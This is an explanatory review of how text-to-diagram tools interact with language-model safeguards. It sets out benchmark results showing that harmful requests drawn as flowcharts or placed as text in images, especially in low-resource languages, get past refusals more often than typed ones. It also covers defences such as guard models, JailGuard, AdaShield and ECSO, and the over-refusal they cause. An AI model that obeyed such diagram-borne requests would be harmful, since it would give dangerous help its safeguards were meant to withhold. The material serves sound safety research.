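# Text-to-diagram tools and the safeguards of language models: misuse risks, assessment and responsibility

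## How text-to-diagram tools work and where safeguards sit

Text-to-diagram tools turn a written description into a diagram, chart or slide. Software teams use them to show how a system fits together, teachers to illustrate lessons, and office workers to prepare presentations. Many of these tools are older than the current wave of AI. Graphviz came out of Bell Labs in the 1990s, PlantUML appeared in 2009 and Mermaid in 2014. In all three, a person types a few lines in a simple notation, and the program positions the boxes and arrows. Mermaid's developers wanted to fix what they call "doc-rot", the tendency of documentation to fall out of date because redrawing it takes developers too much time.

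Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the diagram notation that people used to type. Because the notation is text, a user can ask for a flowchart in ordinary English and get one without looking at the notation. The companies that run these models also use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. A diagram tool adds steps between the request and the result. Some safeguards still work when these steps are added, but those built for typed text may have little to examine once the content is a picture.

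### Three designs

In the dominant design in software engineering, a language model writes diagram code and a second program, the renderer, turns it into a picture or an interactive page. Diagram code is short text, in a language such as Mermaid, PlantUML or Graphviz's DOT, that describes a diagram's boxes and arrows. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a systematic review, found that models typically express their diagrams in PlantUML, Mermaid or a similar machine-readable form. In *TEXT2ARCH*, Garg, Mittal and Gupta (2026) assembled 75,127 examples for architecture diagrams, each with a description, the DOT code and the figure. Part of the design's appeal is that if an arrow points to the wrong box, a person can change one line and render again.

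An image model generates the pixels of a diagram directly from the description, without writing code first. This means there is no code that could fail to compile, but correcting a misspelt label requires editing the image or generating it again. The process also need not produce a text version of the finished diagram at any stage.

A slide service builds a whole presentation from a topic or a document. It plans an outline, writes the text of each slide, picks or generates charts and pictures, and arranges everything on a template. It may well use both of the other designs internally. If it splits the work into many separate calls to a model, a filter that checks each call may examine only one slide at a time, although the overall meaning is clear only from the outline and the finished deck.

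### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "show how a library lends a book". With diagram code and a renderer, the language model might write this in Mermaid:

```
flowchart TD
    A[Reader brings book to desk] --> B{Is the card valid?}
    B -->|No| C[Renew the card]
    C --> B
    B -->|Yes| D[Scan book and set due date]
    D --> E[Reader takes book home]
```

Square brackets make a box and curly brackets a decision. The words between vertical bars label an arrow.

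The language model receives the most information: the user's sentence, the earlier conversation, the operator's standing instructions, and a description of the diagram tool with the notation it accepts. It produces the six lines above and, in a simple set-up, never receives the picture. The renderer receives only those six lines. It checks that the notation is well formed and computes a layout. It has no information about why anybody wants the diagram, so it would lay out the steps of a burglary the same way it lays out the steps of a loan. The user gets the picture, in Mermaid's case as SVG, a web format that stores shapes and text.

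The labels remain plain text until they reach the renderer, so a filter placed between the model and the renderer can search for "Is the card valid?" without image recognition. An image model outputs the same label only as pixels, so software has to recognise the letters before it can check them.

### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can do

Strong models now write diagram code that usually renders. In *OmniDiagram*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn text descriptions into LaTeX, Mermaid and PlantUML. The code ran without error 91.4% of the time for Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 87.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Results depend heavily on the test, however, and GPT-5-mini reached only 57.5% on a separate set of Mermaid tasks. After special training, even an open model with 3 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, reached 90.3% on the main test. In *MermaidSeqBench*,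 Shbita, Ahmed and DeLuca (2025) compared seven sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model on sequence diagrams, which show messages passing between the parts of a system. The largest gains came between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the biggest models' syntax scores were close to the maximum.

A diagram that renders can still be wrong. In *Math-Vision Diagrams*, Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,920 descriptions of figures from mathematics competitions, with one attempt at each. Nine models wrote code and two drew the image directly. The code models produced a valid picture between 70.7% and 93.2% of the time, and the image models did so 99.6% and 100% of the time. The team measured accuracy by how much the edges in each picture overlapped with those in the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 1,068 descriptions that every model rendered, the two best code models scored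 0.171 and 0.163, while the image models scored 0.129 and 0.130. Three code models did worse than both image models.

All these overlap scores are low, partly because the measure penalises a correct figure that is shifted slightly to one side. Other models wrote the descriptions from the finished figures, so the test measures a model's ability to redraw a figure much more than its ability to devise one. When the team inspected 200 outputs by hand, the most common fault was missing, misplaced or invented labels. All three papers tested older models, and current assistants probably do better.

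Most users encounter these abilities inside an assistant. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* announced a feature that draws within the conversation, either when the user asks or when the model chooses to add a visual. It is on by default and available on every plan. Other diagram makers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which an assistant calls outside software. *Update to the Lucid MCP Server* (Gaag, 2026) announced in January 2026 that Lucid's connection, which assistants had used to search and summarise documents, could now create diagrams from a prompt. Anthropic lists a similar connector for the design company Figma. According to Figma's instructions, its tool works much like the library example, taking Mermaid and returning an editable diagram.

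Agents, which are models that carry out work in several steps with little supervision, also use diagram tools. According to *draw.io MCP server and plugins for AI assistants*, the documentation of a popular diagram editor, plugins for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI write diagram files directly into a user's project. One of draw.io's servers can also read and change diagram files already on the computer. A language model and the tools, renderers and other models that exchange data with it form a tool chain. In a chain like this, one step may produce a diagram that the next step uses before any person has looked at it.

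### How a model takes in a picture

Diagrams can also be a model's input. A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can upload a flowchart and ask what it means.

In a common arrangement, software cuts the image into a grid of small squares, or patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, converts each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The model then processes the picture and the typed question as a single sequence.

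This procedure need not produce a transcript, so the words in a flowchart's boxes can affect the answer without ever existing as characters that a text filter could search. The model does pick up much of what the picture contains, including the arrows. Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse task, in which a model receives a diagram as an image and writes code to reproduce it. Gemini-3-Flash's code ran in 82.4% of cases, and a judging model scored the results 73.6 out of 100 for visual likeness. *Diagram-MMU* (2026) tests similar skills on scientific diagrams, with tasks in recovering code, editing and answering questions. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) treats writing and reading diagrams as separate tasks with different benchmarks. This distinction is also useful for safety, since different safeguards apply to each task.

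### Where safeguards can act

Developers can intervene at five points. Before release, they train the model on many harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines requests of that kind. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it. This filter is often a guard model, a separate model that classifies text or images as safe or unsafe. An output filter checks the answer in the same way. The renderer can reject dangerous code or make it harmless. Account monitoring covers many requests over time and gives the provider grounds to warn or ban a user.

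A diagram does not meet all five in the same way.

| Safeguard point | Diagram uploaded to a model | Diagram made from a model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Helps if what the model learned from typed requests carries over to pictures | Helps when the model decides whether to write the content |
| Input filter | Misses the content if it examines only typed text | Examines the user's request in words |
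| Output filter | Examines the answer, whatever form the request took | Can search labels in diagram code; needs image recognition for an image model's output |
| Renderer | Plays no part | Checks what the code can do, and ignores what the diagram is about |
| Account monitoring | Depends on whether logs keep the image or a description of it | May fall between the model's provider and the tool's maker |

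In the renderer's row, "safe" refers only to protecting the computer that draws the diagram. Mermaid offers four security levels. The default, "strict", encodes HTML tags so that a browser displays them as text, and it disables clicks. "Antiscript" removes only script elements, "loose" permits both tags and clicks, and "sandbox" draws the diagram in an isolated frame where scripts cannot run. Kashyap and colleagues took comparable precautions in their benchmark by running the models' Python drawing code in a separate process with no network access and a 30-second limit. Such measures are imperfect, and Mermaid's maintainers say they can hardly guarantee that no loopholes remain. The measures also don't block harmful text inside a diagram's boxes, which they were not designed to do.

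The hosted draw.io server requires no account and stores no diagrams. This is good for privacy, but it means the company has no user history to examine, so account monitoring is left to whoever runs the assistant. If someone runs a small open model and a renderer on their own machine, neither company has a record, and the only safeguards left are the model's training and whatever the user chooses to install.

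The bypass rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers despite its safeguards. Papers usually call this the attack success rate. If a model answers 30 of 200 such requests, its bypass rate is 15%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests the researchers chose, how they decided what counts as a harmful answer, and whether they tested a bare model or a product with its filters on. It also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers also need to test typed requests and diagrams separately, because a model that rarely answers harmful typed requests may answer the same requests more often when they are presented as diagrams.

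### Three questions to keep apart

Diagrams can figure in misuse by three routes, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others.

A person may give a multimodal model a diagram as input, and the model might then help with something it would refuse in typed text. The main safeguards against this are the model's training and the input filter. A text-to-diagram tool isn't needed, since a hand-drawn diagram could work as well.

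Rendering a model's output as a diagram might make harmful instructions easier to follow. The diagram might also carry code that leaks data from the computer of whoever opens it. In that case, the user may be the victim of an outsider who planted text in a document that the model read.

People may also use a diagram or slide deck to deceive others, even when the model, the filters and the renderer all work as intended and the file cannot harm a computer. This risk depends on whether a false claim becomes more convincing, or easier to produce, as a professional-looking chart.

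## Why a model may accept in a diagram what it refuses in text

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly through typed examples. This training may not carry over to the same content in an image, so a user who uploads a flowchart may get help with something the model would refuse in a typed message. The difference between the bypass rates for diagrams and text is called the modality gap, where a modality is a form of input such as text, image or sound.

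Researchers measure the modality gap by giving a model the same requests as text and as images, then subtracting the percentage it answers as text from the percentage it answers as images. If a model answers 4 of 100 requests as text and 24 of the same 100 as images, the gap is 20 percentage points. Comparing different models or different sets of requests can't show a modality gap, because the models or the requests might account for the difference.

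Diagrams complicate the subtraction. A flowchart of a harmful procedure usually lists steps that the bare request leaves out. It also turns words into pixels and arranges them in boxes joined by arrows. Let r be the bypass rate for the bare typed request, s the rate when the user types out the steps as well, p the rate for those steps as plain text in an image, and f the rate for the flowchart. Then:

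f − r = (s − r) + (p − s) + (f − p)

The difference s − r measures the effect of supplying the steps, p − s measures the effect of moving the words into a picture, and f − p measures the effect of drawing them as a diagram. A study that reports only f and r may attribute to the diagram an effect that a typed list would also have had.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model learns to refuse from training examples that are nearly all typed. If so, it learns to respond to certain typed words, and a vision encoder may deliver the same words in a form too different from those examples to trigger a refusal. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), a paper on defences, looked for this effect in Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model. It used unsafe keywords from six risk categories to mark out a region of the model's internal space that corresponds to "unsafe", then measured how close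 the pieces of a harmful image came to that region. Images that got past the safeguards lay farther from the region than images the model refused. This is a correlation in one model, but it suggests how a model could recognise what an image contains and still fail to treat it as dangerous.

Another explanation is that the input filter may examine only typed text, so it misses harmful words in an attached picture when the typed message is harmless. If so, the model itself may be no weaker with images than with text, and the fault lies in the product built around it.

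The framing of the task may matter too. A person who uploads a diagram often types a neutral instruction, such as a request to explain it, and the model may then treat the harmful content as material to describe or edit. People get similar results when they ask a model to summarise or translate a harmful typed passage, so this explanation doesn't depend on images.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If filters cause the gap, it should disappear when researchers test the model without a filter. If framing is the whole cause, the gap should disappear when researchers submit the image without a typed instruction, or when they type the same content under the same instruction. If training data is responsible, the gap should remain after both changes and be largest where the model has had the least safety training. A commercial product could easily have all three weaknesses.

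### Plain words in a picture

The simplest test puts a typed request into an image and changes nothing else. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, ran this test in seven languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Czech, Valencian and Slovenian. Their requests came from AttaQ, a public collection of 1,402 harmful prompts in seven categories, including deception, violence and substance abuse. They drew three samples of 140 prompts and gave each prompt to three models as text and as an image, both with and without a standing instruction to disregard safeguards. A fourth model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

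The table gives the bypass rates without the added instruction, first for the typed request and then for the image.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
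| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |

In English, the gap is small: the three models average just under 5% for typed requests and 4% for images, and Llama 4 Scout was safer with images. In Slovenian, the average rises from about 5% for typed requests to 24% for images. The non-English prompts were machine-translated, and some were probably clumsy, but the typed version and the image contained the same sentence, so bad translation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

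The images were sent without a typed message, so a neutral framing cannot have caused these gaps. The pattern across languages fits the training explanation better. Refusal examples are most common in English, and a model with less training in Slovenian might still recognise a harmful sentence when it is typed but miss it in a picture.

Refusals sometimes fell by more than harmful answers rose. When GPT-4.1 mini received Slovenian requests as images, its refusal rate fell by 25 points, from 79% to 54%, but its bypass rate rose by only 19 points. When the instruction to disregard safeguards was added to an image, the same model's bypass rate did not change in Slovenian and fell in the other six languages, perhaps because such an open attempt is itself a warning sign. Derner and Batistič ran these tests on a single day in June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested.

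### From words to flowcharts

In *MLingualFC*, Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested flowcharts rather than images of single sentences. They took a set of harmful English requests that Zhang and colleagues (2025) had turned into flowcharts, translated the labels into Spanish, Romanian, German, Hindi and Punjabi, and rendered each chart in three layouts with Graphviz. Each chart came with a neutral typed message. The reported percentages imply 47 to 50 requests for each language and layout.

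The benchmark is useful because it includes two controls. The team also gave the models the same steps as typed text, with a similar neutral message, and separately gave them the harmful request by itself. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a bypass. All three target models are open and small. Each cell below shows the bypass rates for the bare request, the typed steps and the flowchart (averaged over the three layouts), in that order.

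| Language | Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | Gemma-4 (E4B) | Pangea (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 / 30 / 80% | 2 / 2 / 21% | 2 / 20 / 60% |
| Spanish | 8 / 32 / 81% | 2 / 4 / 35% | 10 / 18 / 45% |
| Romanian | 22 / 44 / 77% | 6 / 6 / 45% | 20 / 40 / 40% |
| German | 16 / 34 / 83% | 0 / 2 / 52% | 10 / 36 / 45% |
| Hindi | 30 / 64 / 38% | 2 / 8 / 67% | 34 / 32 / 0% |
| Punjabi | 24 / 66 / 3% | 10 / 14 / 9% | 52 / 52 / 1% |

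For Qwen2.5-VL in English, the total rise from the bare request to the flowchart is 78 points. Typing out the steps accounts for 28 points, and presenting them as a flowchart accounts for the other 50. Comparing only the bare request with the flowchart would therefore overstate the flowchart's effect by more than half. For Gemma-4 in English, typing out the steps makes no difference, and the whole 19-point increase comes with the flowchart. Pangea in Romanian shows no difference between the typed steps and the flowchart.

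The typed steps and the flowchart both came with a neutral message, so framing can't fully explain the difference in responses. It could still contribute if a neutral message distracts a model more when the content is in a picture. Filters are also an unlikely cause, because the team ran the open models itself and describes no separate filter in front of them.

These results don't show whether the boxes and arrows matter or only the change from text to image. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on one small open model, where the same words got through 32% of the time as plain text in an image and 88% of the time as a flowchart. If that held generally, most of the effect would come from the diagram form, and the near absence of an English gap in *Beyond Words* would make sense. One reason might be that a chart of steps resembles unfinished work, which a model tends to complete. But one small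 model is weak evidence for a general rule, and Makwana and colleagues didn't use plain text in an image as a control.

The weakness also varies widely between models. On 50 requests, Zhang and colleagues found that flowchart images bypassed the safeguards of four models 90 to 94% of the time, but the rate was 30% for GPT-4o, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the rates don't describe current products. Still, a high bypass rate isn't inherent in diagrams, since some developers had largely avoided it by early 2025.

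### When a low rate is not safety

Qwen2.5-VL answered 3% of the Punjabi flowcharts harmfully, Gemma-4 9% and Pangea 1%. When the same steps were typed in Punjabi, the rate was 66% for Qwen2.5-VL and 52% for Pangea. These two models probably could not read the script in the image, which is a simpler explanation than their having much better safeguards for Punjabi in pictures than in text.

A model's bypass rate is roughly c × a, where c is the share of images whose content the model understands and a is the share of understood requests that it answers harmfully. Suppose a model understands 5% of the charts in some script and gives harmful answers to 60% of those. Its bypass rate is 3%. A second model that understands every chart and gives harmful answers to 3% has the same rate. Only the second model has effective safeguards, and the first will become more dangerous if its developer improves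 its recognition of that script.

Makwana and colleagues looked at individual answers to see why the rate was low. When they typed a harmful request in Hindi with its steps, Qwen2.5-VL understood it and declined to give harmful instructions. When they supplied the same content as a Hindi flowchart, the model mistook one version for an exam preparation plan and another for directions on working with bamboo. Both answers were harmless, but neither was a refusal. Gemma-4, which evidently recognised Hindi well enough to follow the charts, had a rate of 67% in Hindi, its highest in any language.

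Scoring such answers also requires care. Native speakers rated some of the responses, and their results were within 3 points of the automatic scores for Gemma-4 in Hindi, but in Punjabi they differed by almost 13 points for one layout.

A tester can distinguish a model's ability to read diagrams from the strength of its safeguards by giving it harmless flowcharts in the same script and asking what they contain. If the model fails at that, the tester can learn very little from its bypass rate on harmful charts. A refusal is evidence that the model read the chart and its safeguards worked, because a model that can't recognise the script tends to produce something irrelevant.

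### Whether pictures are weaker in general

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 100,440 harmful pairs of image and text in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. It covers eight kinds of harm, among them fraud, malware and physical harm. In 49,440 of the pairs, the image carries most of the harm and the typed question is relatively innocent. In the other 51,000, the typed question is plainly harmful and the image is a harmless background, such as an ordinary office beside a question about fraud.

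Across seven families of open models, the average bypass rate was 32% when the harm was mainly in the image and 47% when it was mainly in the text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if image safeguards were simply weaker, but it doesn't rule out a modality gap. The two halves contain different requests, and both include an image, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of moving one request from text to picture. It does show that typed requests can remain the larger problem for an open model.

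In the half of the benchmark with harmful images, the bypass rate was 21% for pictures without words, 35% for words in an image, and 40% for a picture with words beneath it. Words make the harmful request explicit, which helps the model understand it, and here that seems to have mattered more than any extra caution the words provoked. A flowchart also has explicit words, but the benchmark has no category for diagrams, and its combined images only place a picture above text, so none of these rates can be used as an estimate for flowcharts.

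Language again had opposite effects in the two halves. When the harm was in the image, models did worse in English and Chinese than in the other eight languages, at 34% against 32%. When the harm was in the typed text, they did better in English and Chinese, at 44% against 48%. Shi and colleagues attribute the first result partly to comprehension. In one example, a model gave harmful help with malware when the material was in English but misinterpreted the Arabic version, so its Arabic answer only seemed safe. They expect such risks to surface as models get better at other languages. The first result does not necessarily conflict with *Beyond Words*, where English images were the safest, because all seven languages there use the Latin alphabet and are easier for these models to recognise.

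The average bypass rate for the small Qwen models fell with each generation, from 54% in Qwen2 to 47% in Qwen2.5 and 31% in Qwen3. Three stronger models, including Google's Gemini-3, averaged 25%. Gemini-3's rates were 16% for pictures, 21% for words in an image and 32% for the two together.

### Evidence from inside the models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, came closest to separating the explanations. They combined 472 harmful goals with eight image conditions and three kinds of typed query. The image conditions included no image, blank and harmless images, pictures of the harmful activity, and images of harmful text in three styles. The typed query was an openly harmful request, an unrelated harmless one, or a neutral one about the activity in the image. Ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, run without commercial filters,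 each answered about 11,300 combinations.

On average, the models refused 93% of openly harmful typed queries sent without an image. When the query was neutral, they refused 88% of the time if the harmful words were in the image, and 65% of the time if the image showed a harmful activity without stating it in words. Individual models differed widely, with GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refusing only 10% of the harmful pictures and Qwen3.5-9B refusing 93%.

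So a good deal of what models learn from typed examples carries over to words in an image, provided the model recognises them. The models also refused harmless typed questions more often when an accompanying image contained unrelated harmful text, between 11% and 60% of the time, compared with between 1% and 6% when there was no image. The words in the image had evidently reached whatever part of the model produces refusals.

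These figures are compatible with the finding by Shi and colleagues that models gave fewer harmful answers for pictures without words than for words in an image. Li and colleagues counted refusals, while Shi and colleagues counted harmful answers, and both can be lower for pictures without words. A model shown a photograph may go along with the request and still say nothing useful to a criminal, because what the person wants isn't clear from the picture.

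Li and colleagues also searched inside the models for the neurons that produce refusals. For typed requests, they found an average of 88 per model, fewer than one in ten thousand. Suppressing these neurons lowered refusals by between 9 and 33 points on requests similar to the ones used to find them. The same search with harmful pictures found between 0 and 9 neurons, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. In a separate analysis, about five patterns of activity captured the distinction between safe and unsafe text, while images needed at least 50. The contrast also appeared in models trained on images and text together from the start, so it isn't only a side effect of adding vision to a finished language model.

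Together with the other benchmarks, this is evidence that filters are not the main cause, because the gap appears in bare open models, which have none. A filter that checks only typed text could still widen the gap in a commercial product, and users could not tell the filter's fault from the model's. The training explanation has the most support, from the language pattern in *Beyond Words* and from the dependence of refusals on recognised words. Framing also plays some part, since Li and colleagues found that the typed query influenced refusals more than the image did.

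The words in a flowchart are explicit and usually legible, so Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model should refuse harmful flowcharts almost as often as harmful typed text. The small models in *MLingualFC* often did not. The two studies tested different models, which may be enough to explain the conflict, and Li and colleagues did not test diagrams. Splitting a request into short labels may also make each one look harmless, or the layout may encourage the model to fill in detail. A good test would keep the words, the typed message and the model fixed, and change only whether boxes and arrows connect the words. *A Factorized Benchmark for Disentangling Multimodal Jailbreak Vulnerabilities* (2026) partly does this. It tests 16 open and commercial models on controlled combinations of the harmful goal, the framing, the content of the picture and the form in which the instruction arrives.

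### Results for frontier models

The best-matched comparison on recent commercial models found almost no overall difference between text-only prompts and prompts with images. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced testers had written 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and the team ran them in English and Mexican Spanish. People rated the answers, and the bypass rate was 26.0% for text alone and 24.4% with images. In English, the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 11.6% for text and 10.9% with images, and those for GPT-5 were 17.7% and 18.6%.

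Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about diagrams. The team counted any rating above "not at all harmful" as a success for the attacker, so its success rates cannot be compared with those of benchmarks that count only seriously harmful answers. Also, in 211 of the 363 image versions, the harmful words were still in the typed message, beside a harmless picture. Only 89 put text inside the image, and an average over all 363 could easily hide a weakness that affects those 89. The Spanish results showed some sign of this unevenness, with harmful pictures becoming more effective while persuasive wording and role-play became less effective.

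The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes both text-only attacks and attacks that combine text with an image. According to the MLCommons white paper, testers first grade each model on ordinary hazardous prompts and then apply publicly known attacks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two scores the Resilience Gap, and it reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. The Resilience Gap doesn't compare how a model handles text with how it handles images, and the headline figure for the 39 models gives no separate rate for diagrams. The page of text-only results, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, doesn't name the systems, so a buyer can't use it to compare products.

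Developers' own statements have a similar limitation. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI says the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human testers. OpenAI does not separate typed messages from uploaded flowcharts in this claim, though it may well hold for both. The clearest recent figures for flowcharts with a typed control come from the three small open models in *MLingualFC*, and those results are a poor guide to a frontier model that has had far more safety training and runs behind its developer's filters.

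## Defences for diagram inputs and what they cost

Developers can check a diagram before the model answers, change how the model answers, or check the answer before the user receives it. The modality gap is one reason to do so. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that moving a harmful instruction from typed text into an image raised the average bypass rate by 11.6 percentage points.

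Every defence risks over-refusal, which means refusing or degrading harmless requests. A product that rejected every flowchart would have a bypass rate of zero for flowcharts, but nobody could use it to explain a harmless one. A low bypass rate therefore means little without a matching over-refusal rate.

### Checking the input

A guard model can examine an uploaded picture along with the typed message. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta built from an 11-billion-parameter multimodal model. It receives a list of 13 hazard categories, the conversation with its image, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories involved.

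The guard is much better at judging answers than prompts. On Meta's own test set, it caught 91.6% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones, compared with 62.3% and 5.2% for prompts. A prompt with a picture is often ambiguous, as when someone asks "how do I buy this" about a photo of several objects, but the answer usually makes clear what the person meant.

JailGuard, another input check, makes several altered copies of the input, runs each through a model and compares the answers. Some attacks depend on finely tuned pixels and stop working when the picture changes slightly, so widely differing answers may indicate an attack.

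### Adding a safety instruction

A developer can also leave the image unchanged and add a warning to the prompt. In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote a fixed instruction that tells the model to look for dangerous text or objects in the image and to consider the image and the request together. If the content is harmful, the model should reply "I am sorry". To limit over-refusal, they also told the model to carry out the request if the content is not harmful.

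The adaptive version was adopted because the fixed version worked poorly on legal, economic and health topics. A second language model rewrites the instruction until the target model refuses a sample harmful request. The system tests the new wording on other examples and stores it with that request. For each new request, the software finds the most similar stored one and adds its instruction. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which used this version as one of its defences, the software can skip the instruction when no stored request is similar enough. Neither version requires retraining, so a company can use them with a model it only rents.

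Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FC-Attack*, also tested these defences on the 50 requests in their flowchart study. They counted a request as a bypass if any of its three layouts got through. The table gives the bypass rates.

| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 Vision | JailGuard | AdaShield, static | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
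| GPT-4o | 30% | 28% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 84% | 86% | 12% | 4% |
| LLaVA-Next | 92% | 78% | 80% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 90% | 82% | 82% | 10% | 6% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 90% | 80% | 78% | 4% | 2% |
| **Average** | **58.6%** | **51.7%** | **51.4%** | **6.9%** | **1.7%** |

The two input checks made little difference, while adding a paragraph of instructions to the prompt stopped nearly every attack. *MMJ-Bench* (2024) found a similar effect on a different set of harmful images. Across six open models, AdaShield cut the average bypass rate from about 22% to 3.5% with the static instruction and 2.0% with the adaptive one. None of these models is current. Neither test used attacks designed to get around the instruction, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

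### Why a guard can miss a picture made of words

Llama Guard 3 Vision prevented only about one in eight of the flowchart bypasses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both input checks suit visual content better than flowcharts, which consist mainly of text. JailGuard probably works less well on flowcharts because they remain legible after small changes, so the model gives much the same harmful answer to every altered copy and the comparison detects no attack. Wang and colleagues make the same point about older defences that clean up pixels, which do little when a person could read the harmful content.

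The guard model's weakness is harder to explain, but its training data may be part of the reason. Chi and colleagues paired text-only examples from an earlier guard with dummy images, which would train the new guard to look for harmful content in the typed message and ignore the picture. Resolution may also matter. The guard rescales each image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels, which could make small labels on a tall chart hard to read.

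Zhang and colleagues' test also put the guard at a disadvantage, because they used it only to judge inputs, which is the weaker of its two modes. The 51.7% figure does not measure how well the guard would work as a filter on the models' answers.

### What the added instruction costs

To measure how much defences reduce performance on harmless tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran MM-Vet, a test in which models answer open questions about pictures. It covers recognition, reading text, general knowledge, writing, spatial reasoning and mathematics. Higher scores are better.

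| Model | No defence | AdaShield, static | AdaShield, adaptive | Loss with adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.0 | 45.1 | 49.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-Next | 38.8 | 37.0 | 36.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.0 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 5.2 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 36.7 | 16.4 |

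Whether this is worthwhile depends on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 4.3 points, and its bypass rate fell from 94% to 4%. GPT-4o mini lost more than twice as many points but gained protection against only five of the 50 requests.

The losses were also uneven across skills. InternVL-2.5's score for reading text fell from 55.4 to 46.1, while its knowledge score fell from 42.6 to 19.3. If diagrams follow the same pattern, a model could still read a flowchart's labels but would lose more of its ability to explain the flowchart.

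Wang and colleagues had reported no loss of general ability on standard harmless tests. The adaptive version should skip the instruction for harmless requests, but drops of this size suggest that it often added the instruction anyway. The result probably depends on the similarity threshold and on how strongly the warning affects a given model.

Refusals of harmless requests are easy to miscount. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, audited their earlier experiments with eight open models and several simplified defences, including an instruction in the style of AdaShield. Their software had counted an answer as a refusal if it contained words such as "harmful" or "unsafe". But the defences made models discuss whether a request was harmful before answering it, so the software flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless questions. A language model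 acting as judge put the number of real refusals at about 138, or 0.52% of usable answers. The same error can make a defence look more effective against harmful requests than it is. AdaShield's training procedure could be affected too, because it checks for phrases like "I am sorry" to decide whether a new instruction has worked.

A refusal rate of 0.52% is consistent with a large drop on MM-Vet, because the two teams tested different models and a model can give a shorter or vaguer answer without refusing. A company that counts only refusals will miss these worse answers.

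Some cautious instructions cause many refusals. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) told three open models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not plainly visible, then asked them ordinary questions about photographs. The models often declined questions they had answered correctly without the instruction. Internal measurements showed that the image still influenced the output, and suppressing the internal pattern associated with refusal restored the answers. The instruction concerned uncertainty rather than harm, so the results don't give a refusal rate for AdaShield, but they do show that a model can recognise what is in a picture and still decline to answer.

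### Turning the picture into text

If a model refuses harmful text more reliably than harmful pictures, software can turn the picture into text and let the existing refusal training work. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, built a defence called ECSO on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question about the image in the usual way.
2. The same model judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user gets the answer.
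3. If the answer looks harmful, the model describes the image in words, with the user's question in view so that it keeps the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the description alone, without the image.

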